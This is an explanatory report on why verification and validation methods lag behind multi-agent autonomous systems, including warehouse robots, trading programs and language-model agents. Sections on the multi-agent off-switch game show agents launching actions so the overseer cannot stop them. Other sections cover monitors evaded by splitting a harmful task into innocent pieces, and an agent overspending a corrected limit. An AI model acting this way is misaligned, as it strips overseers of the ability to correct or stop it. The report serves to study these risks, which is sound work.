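# Verification and validation of complex multi-agent autonomous systems: why methods for design, evaluation and maintenance lag behind automation

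## What is a multi-agent autonomous system, and what do verification and validation mean for it?

A multi-agent autonomous system is a group of machines or programs that each choose their own actions and affect one another. Examples include fleets of warehouse robots and automated traders on an exchange. More recently, companies have begun to connect AI agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that those requirements were the right ones. Both checks were developed for software whose makers knew every part of it and could run it twice with the same result. Groups of interacting agents often lack both properties, and engineers have complained for a quarter of a century that the usual checks do not fit them.

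### Agents, autonomy and interaction

An agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Engineers disagree about how much choice makes an agent autonomous. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a consensus paper from a working group of the engineering society IEEE, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that no universal definition exists and list three characteristics of autonomous systems: they make independent decisions to reach a goal, they operate with little human intervention, and their surroundings are complex and unpredictable. The unpredictable surroundings matter most for verification. A robot in an assembly plant may run all day without help, but Leahy and colleagues call it automated rather than autonomous because its makers control conditions so strictly that they can predict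 everything it will do. Even a very simple machine counts as autonomous if it must make its own decisions in a place that nobody could fully describe beforehand.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, directly or through a shared environment. In a warehouse, for example, robots may carry shelves to human packers, with each robot planning its own route. A single robot on a fenced floor is close to the assembly-plant case. When forty robots share the floor, each becomes part of the others' surroundings. A robot that waits at a junction holds up the three behind it, which then reroute and fill a different aisle.

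Trading programs can interact without direct contact. Each one reads prices and places orders within fractions of a second, and its orders move the prices that the other programs read next.

The clearest definition of a language-model agent comes from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared for the Australian government in August 2026. The agent runs in a loop in which the model plans a next step, acts through tools such as a web search or a company database, and observes the outcome. Surrounding software turns the model's text into actions and can pause for human approval, so an operator can set how autonomous the agent is. In one of the report's worked examples, a company chatbot receives a contractor's request for a trip to Sydney and passes it as free text to a second agent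 that makes bookings. The text omits the departure city, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. It then buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

Deliberate systems of this last kind were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, banks, marketplaces and start-ups, found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them by design. The main exception was software development, where coding tools start several worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Agents also interacted unintentionally through shared documents, calendars and code.

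A multi-agent system is open when agents can join or leave while it runs, including agents that the system's developer did not build. A stock exchange is open because every firm it admits can connect its own programs. A warehouse fleet from a single supplier is usually closed, but it becomes open if the owner adds cleaning robots from another supplier.

### The right product, built right

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do and must never do. Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, while validating it means checking that the specified system is what its users and surroundings require. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as asking "Are we building the product right?" and validation as asking "Are we building the right product?"

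Suppose the warehouse specification requires that no two robots touch and that every shelf reaches its packer within ten minutes. Engineers could verify both requirements by mathematical proof on a model of the fleet or by many test runs. The robots might still park in front of the fire exit while they wait for work, because nobody wrote a requirement about exits. More verification would not reveal this fault, since the fleet meets its specification. Finding it requires comparing the specification with what the people in the building need, which is part of validation.

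NASA tells its software engineers to make that comparison early, and its handbook describes validation as checking that project documents define the right behaviours. NIST (1996), guidance on health-care software from the US standards institute, adds that engineers should be able to trace each software requirement back to a requirement on the whole system. Some engineering standards instead reserve "validation" for the final check of a finished product against its written requirements, which leaves no word for discovering that the requirements were wrong.

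Writing the specification is harder for agents than for most software. Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, gives the example of a delivery system. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, can easily express that a parcel will "eventually" arrive. This requirement is too weak, because an absurdly late delivery would satisfy it. It is also too strong, because a closed bridge can make delivery impossible, and a system that responded sensibly would then count as faulty. Leahy and colleagues describe the same difficulty with reasonable conduct, which is obvious to a human driver but very hard to write down as requirements. Even a numerical target may not be directly testable. If a vehicle must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight, engineers cannot put unverified vehicles on the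 road for long enough to check. Instead, they derive reliability targets for the sensors, controls and decision software that together would meet the overall target, and that derivation can be wrong.

Evaluation means measuring how a system behaves in tests or trials, with or without a full specification. Assessments of language-model agents rely heavily on it because nobody can list everything that a general-purpose assistant might properly do. Maintenance covers repairs and updates after delivery, along with new checks whenever something changes. For agents that learn, maintenance and verification overlap because, according to Leahy and colleagues, verification has to cover the system as it evolves as well as the version first deployed.

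### The conventional sequence and its assumptions

NIST's *Guideline for Lifecycle Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (1983) sets out a sequence that most engineers would still recognise: requirements, design, programming, testing, installation, and then operation and maintenance. In practice, the team settles the requirements, builds and tests each part, then joins the parts and tests the whole. In regulated industries, an independent assessor then certifies the result, and maintainers take over. Each stage relies on evidence from the one before, and the certificate is meaningful because the product in use is the one the team tested.

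Verification and validation rely on three assumptions, which hold well enough for a payroll program or a brake controller that few people state them. The first is that the system has a known boundary, so testers can say what is inside it and what is part of its environment. The second is that its configuration (the exact set of components, versions, connections and permissions) stays the same between test and use, except for changes that maintainers make on purpose. The third is that its behaviour is repeatable, so a test that passes one day would pass again the next.

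Interacting agents undermine each of these. The system's boundary blurs because a customer's or supplier's agent becomes part of the system once it influences the other agents. The configuration changes during use because agents and the links between them come and go, and some agents can start others. Repeatability fails because a group of language-model agents started twice from the same state may end in different states, and because the agents adapt to one another as they run.

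A single language-model agent already gives varying answers, so some of this trouble would exist without any interaction between agents. Testing agents individually is much less useful when they work as a group because, as Reid and colleagues stress, agents that are each safe alone do not necessarily make a safe system.

Agent systems are also hard to certify, because conventional risk assessment requires a complete list of a system's activities before approval. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental phase because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. The usual solution is to restrict the agents until their possible actions are few enough to assess, which removes much of the flexibility that made agents attractive.

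### Who controls the agents

How far the assumptions fail depends a good deal on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation deploys every agent, sets every permission and can stop the whole system. An insurer's internal claims pipeline is a typical example. The owner can run all the agents together in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no harm, and observe how they interact over many rounds. This testing is expensive, but the owner can do it without anyone else's consent.

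**Federated governance** covers settings where several organisations bring their own agents into a shared environment under common rules, which they either negotiated or accepted from a marketplace operator. Electricity markets already work roughly this way. In South Australia, for example, Tesla's Autobidder software places bids for the Hornsdale battery. Each participant can examine only its own agent, so none can evaluate the whole system. Participants can test jointly if the rules provide for it. Otherwise, each must build imitations of the others' agents, and its results are only as good as its guesses about how those agents were designed.

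Control over consequences also weakens. Reid and colleagues imagine a procurement agent with authority to spend $20,000. Halfway through a negotiation lasting several days, the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's own records. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the corrected limit. A manager could cancel the order if it were inside one company, but between companies the practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

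**Open environments** have no central authority. An agent may be unable to tell who owns the other parties it deals with, or even whether they are AI agents. Reid and colleagues advise operators to treat every counterparty as untrusted. An operator can limit its agent to a few harmless actions or join voluntary schemes for proving identity and reputation, although no widely trusted issuer of agent identities exists yet. Test results also go out of date quickly. A booking agent that passed its trials against a handful of rivals could be competing six months later with dozens that use different tactics.

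A system's tier depends on deployment decisions, not on how capable the agents are, and an organisation can misjudge it. For example, a company that builds a service agent for human customers may believe that it governs everything involved, but when a customer uses an AI browser to talk to the service agent, the system includes an outside agent.

The scheme draws on published research and conversations with industry, and was proposed only for language-model agents, but it seems to fit older systems fairly well. For example, trading firms on an exchange share a rulebook but cannot inspect one another's programs, which is the federated case.

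### A complaint from 2001, 2012 and 2026

Hinchey, Rash and Rouff raised the problem in *Verification and validation of autonomous systems* (2001), at a software workshop of NASA's Goddard centre. The agency was planning missions in which several satellites or rovers would cooperate. They wrote that existing techniques had worked well for large monolithic systems but did not work for autonomous systems that are highly parallel (many processes run at once) and nondeterministic (the same starting conditions can lead to different outcomes).

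By 2012 Winikoff had collected several similar statements. A 2000 paper on NASA's Remote Agent, a program for controlling spacecraft, called verification critical to its acceptance by mission managers. A 2005 research roadmap described the balance between adaptability and predictability as unresolved in theory and in practice. A 2006 review of commercial projects reported that customers required extensive testing, which proved difficult because agent systems "often yield surprises". Winikoff also listed assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system will not misbehave, among the issues holding back adoption.

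He was more positive about design because the field had acquired textbooks, mature methods and solid tools for building agents over the previous decade. But few people used the methods. In a 2008 survey of 25 respondents, mostly academics, 56 per cent of projects followed no agent-specific design methodology. At the field's main conference in 2012, he could identify only 14 of 655 registrants as coming from industry, a count he acknowledged was too low. The assurance gap of 2012 therefore concerned a technology with limited use in business.

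In 2026, Reid and colleagues were writing about products on sale, but they still listed the evaluation of multi-agent systems as an open problem. They found that existing benchmarks rely on simplified simulations, which leaves a wide "validity gap" between what a test measures and what happens in use. They called for new standards and methods specifically for groups of agents.

These statements agree across 25 years, but they all come from specialists in agents and their assurance, who have some professional interest in regarding the problem as unsolved. None of the statements is based on a measurement of the lag. The systems also changed over that time. Verifying a team of rovers run by one space agency is very different from verifying a marketplace of purchasing agents from rival firms, so methods could have improved a great deal since 2001 and still have drawn the same complaint in 2026.

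## Why can agents that each pass their checks fail together?

Engineers usually check a large system by checking its parts and reasoning from them to the whole. This works for compositional properties, which the whole is sure to have if every part has them. If no component of a radio contains lead, the radio contains no lead. This reasoning fails for electric current, because every component may draw less than one amp while the radio blows a two-amp fuse. Groups of agents have both kinds of property, and it is often hard to tell in advance which kind a requirement involves.

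### The blocked corridor

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which state that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both formally, treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo the violation. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good event might still happen. They proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the shelf arrives undamaged" combines "the shelf is never damaged" with "the shelf eventually arrives".

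Testers can observe violations of a safety property but never of a liveness property, because the shelf might still arrive after the test ends. Engineers often work around this by setting a deadline, such as ten minutes, which turns the requirement into a safety property.

Suppose a warehouse corridor is one robot wide and divided into cells, and every robot obeys a single rule, which is to enter a cell only if it is empty. Suppose also that the robots move one at a time, since two robots that detected the same empty cell at the same instant could both drive into it. The robots then cannot collide. They start in separate cells, and each move takes a robot into an empty cell, so they remain in separate cells after any number of moves. This holds regardless of how many robots there are, who built them or where they are going. Freedom from collision is therefore compositional here, and adding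 robots that obey the rule preserves it.

The owner also needs every robot to get through the corridor eventually, which is a liveness property. A robot alone in the corridor drives through. But if two robots enter from opposite ends, they meet in the middle, and each waits forever for the other to leave its cell. Both have obeyed the rule at every step, and inspecting either robot would reveal no fault. The blockage is a small example of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole system that arises from interaction between agents and appears in no agent alone.

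Safety properties, like liveness properties, can fail to compose. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock, a state in which nobody can proceed, as a safety property because a deadlock begins at an identifiable moment. A lone robot in the corridor has this property, but a pair of robots lacks it. It is more useful to distinguish failures by whether they require a forbidden move. A collision does, so a rule about individual moves can prevent it, but a blockage can occur even when every move is allowed.

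A right-of-way rule solves the problem for two robots. A westbound robot that meets an eastbound one backs out, lets it pass and tries again. A larger fleet also needs gaps in the eastbound traffic, since an unbroken stream would keep a westbound robot waiting forever.

Suppose the owner adds a cleaning robot from another maker. It follows the empty-cell rule but has no right-of-way rule, because its maker tested it only in corridors with no other robots. It meets an eastbound shelf robot while travelling west and stops. The shelf robot waits for it to back out, and the corridor is blocked again, although both robots passed their makers' tests.

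### Proofs that rely on the neighbours

The shelf robots relied on an assumption about every other robot in the corridor. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes such assumptions explicit. Engineers prove that each agent guarantees a property if the other agents satisfy an assumption. They then show that the agents' guarantees together satisfy all the assumptions, and conclude that every guarantee holds. The method saves work because each assumption is usually much simpler than a full description of the other agents.

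*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates how easily one process can come to depend on another's timing. Two processes find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. The first process changes only a, and the second changes only b. Suppose a programmer alters the first process so that it copies b and does the subtraction a moment later. It is now correct only if b stays the same in between, which the original version did not require. The second process happens to satisfy this condition, since it changes b only when b is the larger number.

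Assumptions can also be circular, with each agent's proof relying on the other's guarantee. Abadi and Lamport show that such reasoning is sometimes valid. In their example, one process repeatedly copies d into c while another repeatedly copies c into d, and both values start at 0. The first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Together these guarantees correctly imply that both values stay at 0. The first process also guarantees that c eventually equals 1 if d does, and the second again guarantees the reverse. But it would be wrong to conclude that both values eventually equal 1, because neither ever changes.

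Circular assumptions are sound when they are safety properties and each guarantee outlasts its assumption by one step, because a safety property has to fail at a first moment. In *Open Systems in TLA* (1994), Abadi and Lamport define an assume-guarantee statement to mean that if the environment has satisfied the assumption through step n, the component satisfies its guarantee through step n + 1. When two components rely on each other's guarantees, both guarantees hold at the start, and if both hold through one step, both hold through the next. Neither component can therefore be the first to fail. The argument does not work for liveness properties, which fail when something required never happens, because such a failure occurs at no particular instant. For the kind of specification Abadi and Lamport use, the proof generally also requires that no two components change their outputs at the same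 instant, much as the corridor robots must move one at a time.

A liveness proof has to order its assumptions so that they aren't circular. The right-of-way rule makes this possible because the westbound robot backs out without waiting for the eastbound one to do anything. The eastbound robot can then get through, and after that the westbound robot can too.

Assume-guarantee reasoning has limits even when every part is known. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) showed that several assume-guarantee rules are incomplete, meaning that those rules alone cannot prove some true properties. By 1994, Abadi and Lamport had applied their theorem only to toy examples.

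In an open system, there may also be nobody who can enforce A. Abadi and Lamport point out that no system behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. Even a simple digital circuit can give a meaningless output if an input wire carries a voltage halfway between 0 and 1. A company that designs the whole circuit board can prevent this. The maker of the shelf robots can specify that westbound robots give way, but it has no control over the cleaning robot. Once the cleaning robot enters, the proof is still valid, but one of its premises is false, so the owner can no longer rely on it for the corridor. The owner could refuse entry to robots that lack the rule, but this would require authority over entry and a reliable way to inspect newcomers. The open environments that Reid and colleagues describe have no central authority to control entry or carry out inspections.

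### Cascades, feedback and common causes

In the corridor every robot works perfectly, but groups can also fail when one agent makes a mistake that the others pass on. If a job consists of 20 dependent steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds about 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). With 100 steps, the figure falls to about 37 per cent. This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that no later agent corrects an earlier mistake.

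Agents could improve the odds by correcting each other's errors, but some evidence suggests they are poor at it. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain in which one language-model agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. An agent that sees only its own part of the job may be unable to recognise a mistake. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking the final output against the user's original request. They also advise replacing free text between agents with fixed forms, because a blank field for the departure airport would have stopped the mistaken flight booking.

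Feedback can cause trouble even without an initial mistake. Suppose household batteries trade electricity automatically. For every cent that the price is above normal, each battery sells enough to lower the next price by a thousandth of a cent, and it buys in the same proportion when the price is below normal. A maker testing one battery will see it move the price slightly toward normal. With 1,000 batteries, a price one cent too high returns to normal in one step. With 1,500, it overshoots to half a cent below normal, then a quarter of a cent above, and soon settles. With 2,500, it goes to one and a half cents below, then two and a quarter above, and the swings keep growing. The batteries are identical in all three cases, so no test of a single battery could reveal that the swings stop dying away at 2,000 batteries.

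According to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems examined similar interactions in a hypothetical smart grid with household, regional and national agents. They found that feedback and shared signals could affect the stability of the whole grid while each agent stayed within its defined limits. The scenario shows how this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

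Language-model agents can form a loop through shared records instead of prices. One agent may write a false claim in a shared file, which a second agent then treats as fact and a third cites as confirmed. Reid and colleagues call this shared-understanding drift. Each agent may reason correctly from the information it has while the group's conclusions become less accurate.

The battery example is simple enough to solve by hand, but most groups of agents are not. In *On Engineering and Emergence*, Fromm argued that no standard engineering method exists for systems with emergent properties, so designers have to experiment as scientists do. He thought they could learn to predict the kinds of event a system produces, but not exactly when or where these would occur. Still, interaction does not always produce complex behaviour. Fromm notes that only about 2 to 5 per cent of the 256 simplest cellular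 automata (rows of cells that follow a fixed local rule) behave in complex ways.

Shared causes of failure undermine the usual argument for redundancy. Suppose that each of ten agents fails 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 10⁻²⁰. If one cause drives every failure, all ten fail together 1 per cent of the time. Real systems usually fall between these extremes, but if even a tenth of each agent's failures come from a shared cause, all ten fail together about once in 1,000 occasions.

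Agents built on the same language model share a source of error, and even different models make similar mistakes. Kim and others, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied more than 350 models and found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, especially on questions with few possible answers, but the result still makes a majority vote among models weaker evidence than it appears. Letting the models discuss the question before they vote can weaken it further, because they tend to move towards the view their peers seem to hold.

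In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, worries about correlated misbehaviour as well as correlated error. Bad behaviour might spread from one agent to another, or something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, might affect every agent that reads it. He acknowledges that one study of such spread found the risk easy to mitigate at present. He recommends that any model monitoring the agents differ from theirs and ideally come from a different family.

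### Accepting an off switch, alone and together

A corrigible agent allows people to oversee it, correct it and switch it off. Operators rely on corrigibility when other precautions fail. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that it cannot always be established one agent at a time.

They started from a model of a single agent that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Acting is worth u to both the agent and the person, and u may be negative. Switching off is worth 0. The agent is uncertain about u. The person knows u but sometimes makes the wrong decision, and β measures how erratic the person is. When β is close to 0, the person always chooses correctly, and when it is very high, the choice is close to a coin toss. The agent counts as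 corrigible if the expected value of waiting is at least as high as that of acting or switching off.

Agrawal and colleagues showed that if the agent's belief about u is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is corrigible exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. An uncertain agent gains by asking because the person will usually block a harmful action, while a confident agent loses because the person might block a good one by mistake.

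In the version with several agents, they all choose at the same time. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. The definition for a group uses a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium without random choices, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its alternatives.

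The main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent, and one marketing manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60 and their joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other to be worth −0.48, each with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1. Either agent on its own would wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 and acting is worth 0.48.

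Now suppose both agents plan to wait. The first expects a value of 0.39, but it could get 0.41 by launching immediately, because the manager could then no longer choose to run only the other campaign. Once the first agent launches, the second gets 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Both agents launching is the only equilibrium without random choices. By their own estimates, the first agent then expects −0.10 and the second 0.10, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

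The proof depends on how the two campaigns' values combine. If the joint value were u₁ + u₂, the second agent's choice would add the same amount to each of the first agent's three options, so the first agent would face the same decision as when it was alone. When values are additive, a group of any size is corrigible if and only if every member is corrigible on its own.

When values are not additive, the first agent must consider its marginal contribution, which is the joint value minus what the other campaign would earn alone. If the other agent acts, the first agent will still wait only if this contribution passes the single-agent test. In the advertising example, the contribution is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. If the two values are independent, it has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, but the agent would wait only if the mean were no higher than 0.16. Splitting the budget reduced the agent's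 uncertainty by about two-thirds but its expected gain by only a fifth, so the agent was confident enough to act without asking.

This theorem shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. Both agents in the example were barely corrigible to begin with, since 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues describe the additive case as "knife-edge", but their formula suggests that agents further from the limit can tolerate some departure from additivity. If running both campaigns added a fixed bonus of 0.15, the upper limit on μ when the other agent acts would fall from 0.5 to 0.35. An agent with a mean of 0.4 would stop waiting, but one with a mean of 0.1 would still wait.

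Agents can also fail together when margins are not thin. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined two nations whose agents respond to a cyber crisis. Each agent gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so an agent that expects the other to act will act too. The payoffs are invented, but in many ordinary situations waiting is likewise best only if the other side also waits.

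The analysis of advertising agents assumes two agents, one overseer, no communication and full knowledge of each other's beliefs. Communication might let the agents agree to wait, or let them mislead each other. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had earlier studied a case in which one agent defends against an adversary, and worked out what the defender must believe to remain corrigible. Both papers concern idealised agents that maximise expected value. Experiments, such as those Anthropic has run on groups of its own models, are needed to find out whether language-model agents behave this way.

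### Properties that do compose

Several useful properties carry over from agents to groups, and designers can rely on them. The clearest are prohibitions on individual actions, such as entering an occupied cell. These hold for a group of any size if every agent obeys them. An owner can sometimes also enforce them from outside, for example with a floor controller that cuts power to a robot about to enter an occupied cell.

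Such prohibitions work only if the harm lies in a single action. Anderson cites Makins and others, who found that monitoring each agent separately fails when someone divides a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. A monitor would have to check the pieces together to detect the task.

Liveness properties can carry over when the agents' proofs don't depend on each other in a circle, as is the case under the right-of-way rule. Corrigibility carries over when values are additive, and a designer can sometimes arrange this. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems to be approximately additive for this reason. The advertising firm could give each campaign its own budget and audience, so that neither affected the other's value, but it would lose whatever it hoped to gain by coordinating them.

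A single owner can also verify the system part by part and repeat the proof when a part changes. Abadi and Lamport note that for most practical applications it is enough to break a known system into parts and prove what each part needs from the others, without proving that a part would work in every possible setting.

Numerical limits on individual agents also limit the group, although the group's limit grows with the number of agents. If ten purchasing agents may each spend $20,000, together they can spend no more than $200,000. When agents can create other agents, the owner must also limit how many they create or make them all share the original allowance. Nayebi (2026) similarly requires that any sub-agents a corrigible agent builds also obey shutdown commands. That condition covers an agent's own descendants but not agents from other owners.

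## How are such systems designed and modelled, and how far can a model be trusted?

The requirements on a multi-agent system mostly concern the group, but developers can program only the agents and, sometimes, the environment they share. For example, a warehouse owner may want robots to bring every shelf to its packer within ten minutes. No single robot can follow that as an instruction, because when a shelf arrives also depends on what the other robots do. The developers therefore have to find rules for individual robots that make the fleet as a whole meet the deadline.

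Engineers can find out fairly easily what group behaviour a set of rules produces by running the rules and watching what happens. Finding rules that produce a desired behaviour requires a search, and the number of candidates grows very quickly. In the simplest cellular automata, each cell has two states, and its next state depends only on itself and one neighbour on each side, which allows 256 possible rules. With two neighbours on each side, there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. Fromm concluded that designers cannot work purely downwards from the requirements, because they would miss what emerges from interaction, or purely upwards from the rules, because there are too many combinations to try.

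### Designing an organisation

Researchers have published many methods for designing multi-agent systems, and Fromm listed six major ones in 2006. Gaia was among the earliest. In *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (1999), Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny proposed that designers treat a group of agents as an organisation, much like a company whose posts different people can fill. Their example was a British Telecom system that prepares customer quotes for network services.

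The designer starts by listing roles. In the British Telecom case, most roles match a department or contractor (such as the firms that vet customers, the legal division and the network designers), but the customer service division has two, one that deals with the customer and one that manages the quote. The designer then describes each type of interaction between roles, including who starts it, who responds and what information passes between them. To vet a customer, for example, the quote manager chooses a vetting firm, sends it the customer's details and receives a credit rating.

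Next, the designer specifies what each role may do and must do. Permissions cover the information a role can read, change or create. Responsibilities consist of liveness and safety properties. The quote manager's liveness property requires it to vet the customer while collecting their requirements, and then work out a price. If the customer needs a custom-built service, the legal check and the costing run in parallel. Its safety properties forbid a quote if the customer has a bad credit rating or the service is illegal. The designer repeats these steps until the roles and interactions are complete.

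The design stage turns the roles into agents. An agent model assigns roles to types of agent and sets the number of each. In the example, one type of agent takes both customer service roles, and there are between three and ten vetting agents. A services model lists each agent's activities, with their inputs, outputs and the conditions that must hold before and after. An acquaintance model is a diagram of which types of agent send messages to which others. Programmers can then build each agent using ordinary software methods.

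Gaia therefore describes every agent's duties precisely, but it does not predict how the agents will perform together. The acquaintance model helps designers look for communication bottlenecks, yet it leaves out what the messages contain and when agents send them. All of the Gaia models could be identical for a system that keeps up with its workload and one that falls behind. Suppose ten requests for custom services arrive every hour and a single legal agent checks them all. If each check takes five minutes, the agent can handle twelve an hour and keeps up, but if each takes ten minutes, it handles only six and the backlog grows by four every hour.

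Wooldridge and colleagues intended the method for systems of fewer than 100 agents that work towards a common measure of quality, and excluded systems with true conflict between agents. They acknowledged that it did not deal with truly open systems, which they considered arguably the most important application. According to APICe, a research site at the University of Bologna, a later version was better suited to open environments and added organisational rules to govern the agents' joint behaviour. Such rules state what the organisation must achieve or avoid. Designers still have to show that their agents will follow these rules and that doing so has the intended effect.

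Fromm raised the more basic objection that most of these methods require designers to fix the roles and the organisation in advance, whereas agents in a self-organising group may switch roles as circumstances change. He also quoted an earlier survey in which Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, two of whom helped to create Gaia, wrote that building such systems takes "a laborious process of experimentation, trial and error".

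### Models, learning or both

Gaia belongs to a tradition in which engineers model a system and then derive the program from the model. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) argue that this tradition is inadequate for autonomous systems and that machine learning alone cannot replace it. Their criticism of models deserves some weight because both are known for their work on modelling. Sifakis shared a Turing Award for model checking, an automatic search through the states of a mathematical model, and Harel invented statecharts, a widely used notation for describing how systems react to events.

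Sifakis and Harel divide an autonomous agent's work into five functions. Perception identifies objects in the sensor data, and reflection uses them to build and update a model of the surroundings. Goal management chooses which goals to pursue, planning works out the actions, and knowledge management stores what the agent learns. A self-driving car might repeat this cycle every tenth of a second, so a journey could take hundreds of thousands of cycles. A thermostat needs none of these functions, so Sifakis and Harel class it as automated rather than autonomous.

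Model-based engineering has worked well for cars and aircraft, where engineers could analyse the causes of risk and build in protection at the design stage. Sifakis and Harel consider this unrealistic for autonomous agents because their surroundings are too complex. Sensor data can be noisy or ambiguous, parts of the environment are hidden, and unforeseen situations arise.

End-to-end learning avoids the need to describe all this by training a neural network to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking. But Sifakis and Harel point out that no rigorous method exists for validating the network, and that engineers cannot explain its decisions well enough for critical uses. Some manufacturers also update critical software remotely after sale, contrary to normal engineering practice.

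As a compromise, they propose hybrid design, which uses learned components and explicit models for the tasks each suits. For example, a neural network would handle perception and an explicit model would govern decisions. A layered model of the surroundings would connect the two by combining measurements, such as distances, with concepts, such as "pedestrian". They also expect developers to rely more on checks made while the system runs, because design-time analysis would still miss some dangers.

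This would make an agent's decisions easier to verify, but they would still depend on what the network perceived. If the network fails to detect a robot in the corridor, the planner can work correctly from that input and still cause a collision. The proposal also fits language-model agents poorly, because the learned model does the planning, which Sifakis and Harel would keep explicit. The conventional software around the learned model can restrict the agent's tools and check its actions, but does not model why the agent chose those actions.

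Hybrid design is mainly a way to build better individual agents. For a whole system, Sifakis and Harel see simulation and testing as the only realistic means of validation. But the existing theory of testing depends on models, and engineers lack adequate frameworks for modelling a changing set of agents. They normally measure how thorough a set of tests is by how much of a model it covers, so without a good model they have no clear measure of coverage.

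### Drawing the interactions

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, the Fraunhofer researchers whose smart-grid scenario appeared earlier, introduced a simpler kind of model in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025). Agentology is a graphical notation for systems of AI agents, ordinary software and people. Help Net Security described it in January 2026 as an aid to design, review and governance.

One of Agentology's two kinds of diagram, the structure diagram, has separate symbols for deterministic agents, probabilistic agents and humans, who may be rational or irrational. It uses different lines for direct communication and for coordination through the environment, such as traffic lights controlling cars at a crossing. Designers can also mark the events that start a process, the effects it produces and the subsystems within it.

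Process diagrams show how activity develops over time. Solid arrows lead from one process to the next, and dashed arrows show feedback, in which a later process reinforces or inhibits an earlier one. Group-level processes appear above the individual processes that produce them.

One of the examples concerns language models trained on text from the web, some of which other language models wrote. The quality of the web can remain stable if people correct the errors in this text, but errors may accumulate with each round of training if crawlers collect it unchecked. Drawing a diagram of this feedback loop makes it easy to see where a human check belongs and what removing it would do. In a company with dozens of agents, such a diagram might also reveal a loop nobody knew about.

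Agentology's notation gives no way to calculate whether a feedback loop will cause trouble. Darius and colleagues follow Fromm's classification of emergent behaviour, under which a system tends to be stable if it has both reinforcing and inhibiting feedback, and unstable if it has only one kind. The household batteries described earlier have only inhibiting feedback, since each battery pushes the price back towards normal, so by this classification they should be unstable. But whether the price settles depends on the number of batteries, and the diagram is the same for any number. A designer could write the number beside the symbol, but Agentology has no rules for using it in a calculation.

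Darius and colleagues assume that systems with similar structures have similar emergent effects and therefore similar risks. The batteries suggest this is only partly true, because the strength of the feedback matters as well as its direction. The diagrams are better for finding loops that need investigation than for deciding which loops are safe.

### Building a simulation

Agent-based simulation provides the numbers that such diagrams lack. Engineers give each agent rules and let the agents interact in a simulated environment. For example, to find out whether the warehouse could run more robots, they might start with rules for choosing a route and for what to do when another robot is in the way.

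When the agents are programs, the simulation can run the real ones in a virtual environment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Gradient Institute report, recommends setting up language-model agents exactly as the organisation will deploy them. A new tool or a reworded prompt can change the group's behaviour so much that engineers are effectively testing a different agent. Engineers have to use rules or a model to imitate anyone or anything outside their control, such as human packers or another company's agents.

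The simulated environment needs to respond to what the agents do. If ten travel-booking agents buy seats from a fixed list of fares, each one gets the cheapest, whereas a real airline might raise its fares after the first few sales. Reid and colleagues also include the messaging systems, shared databases and safety controls, since any of these can affect how agents interact.

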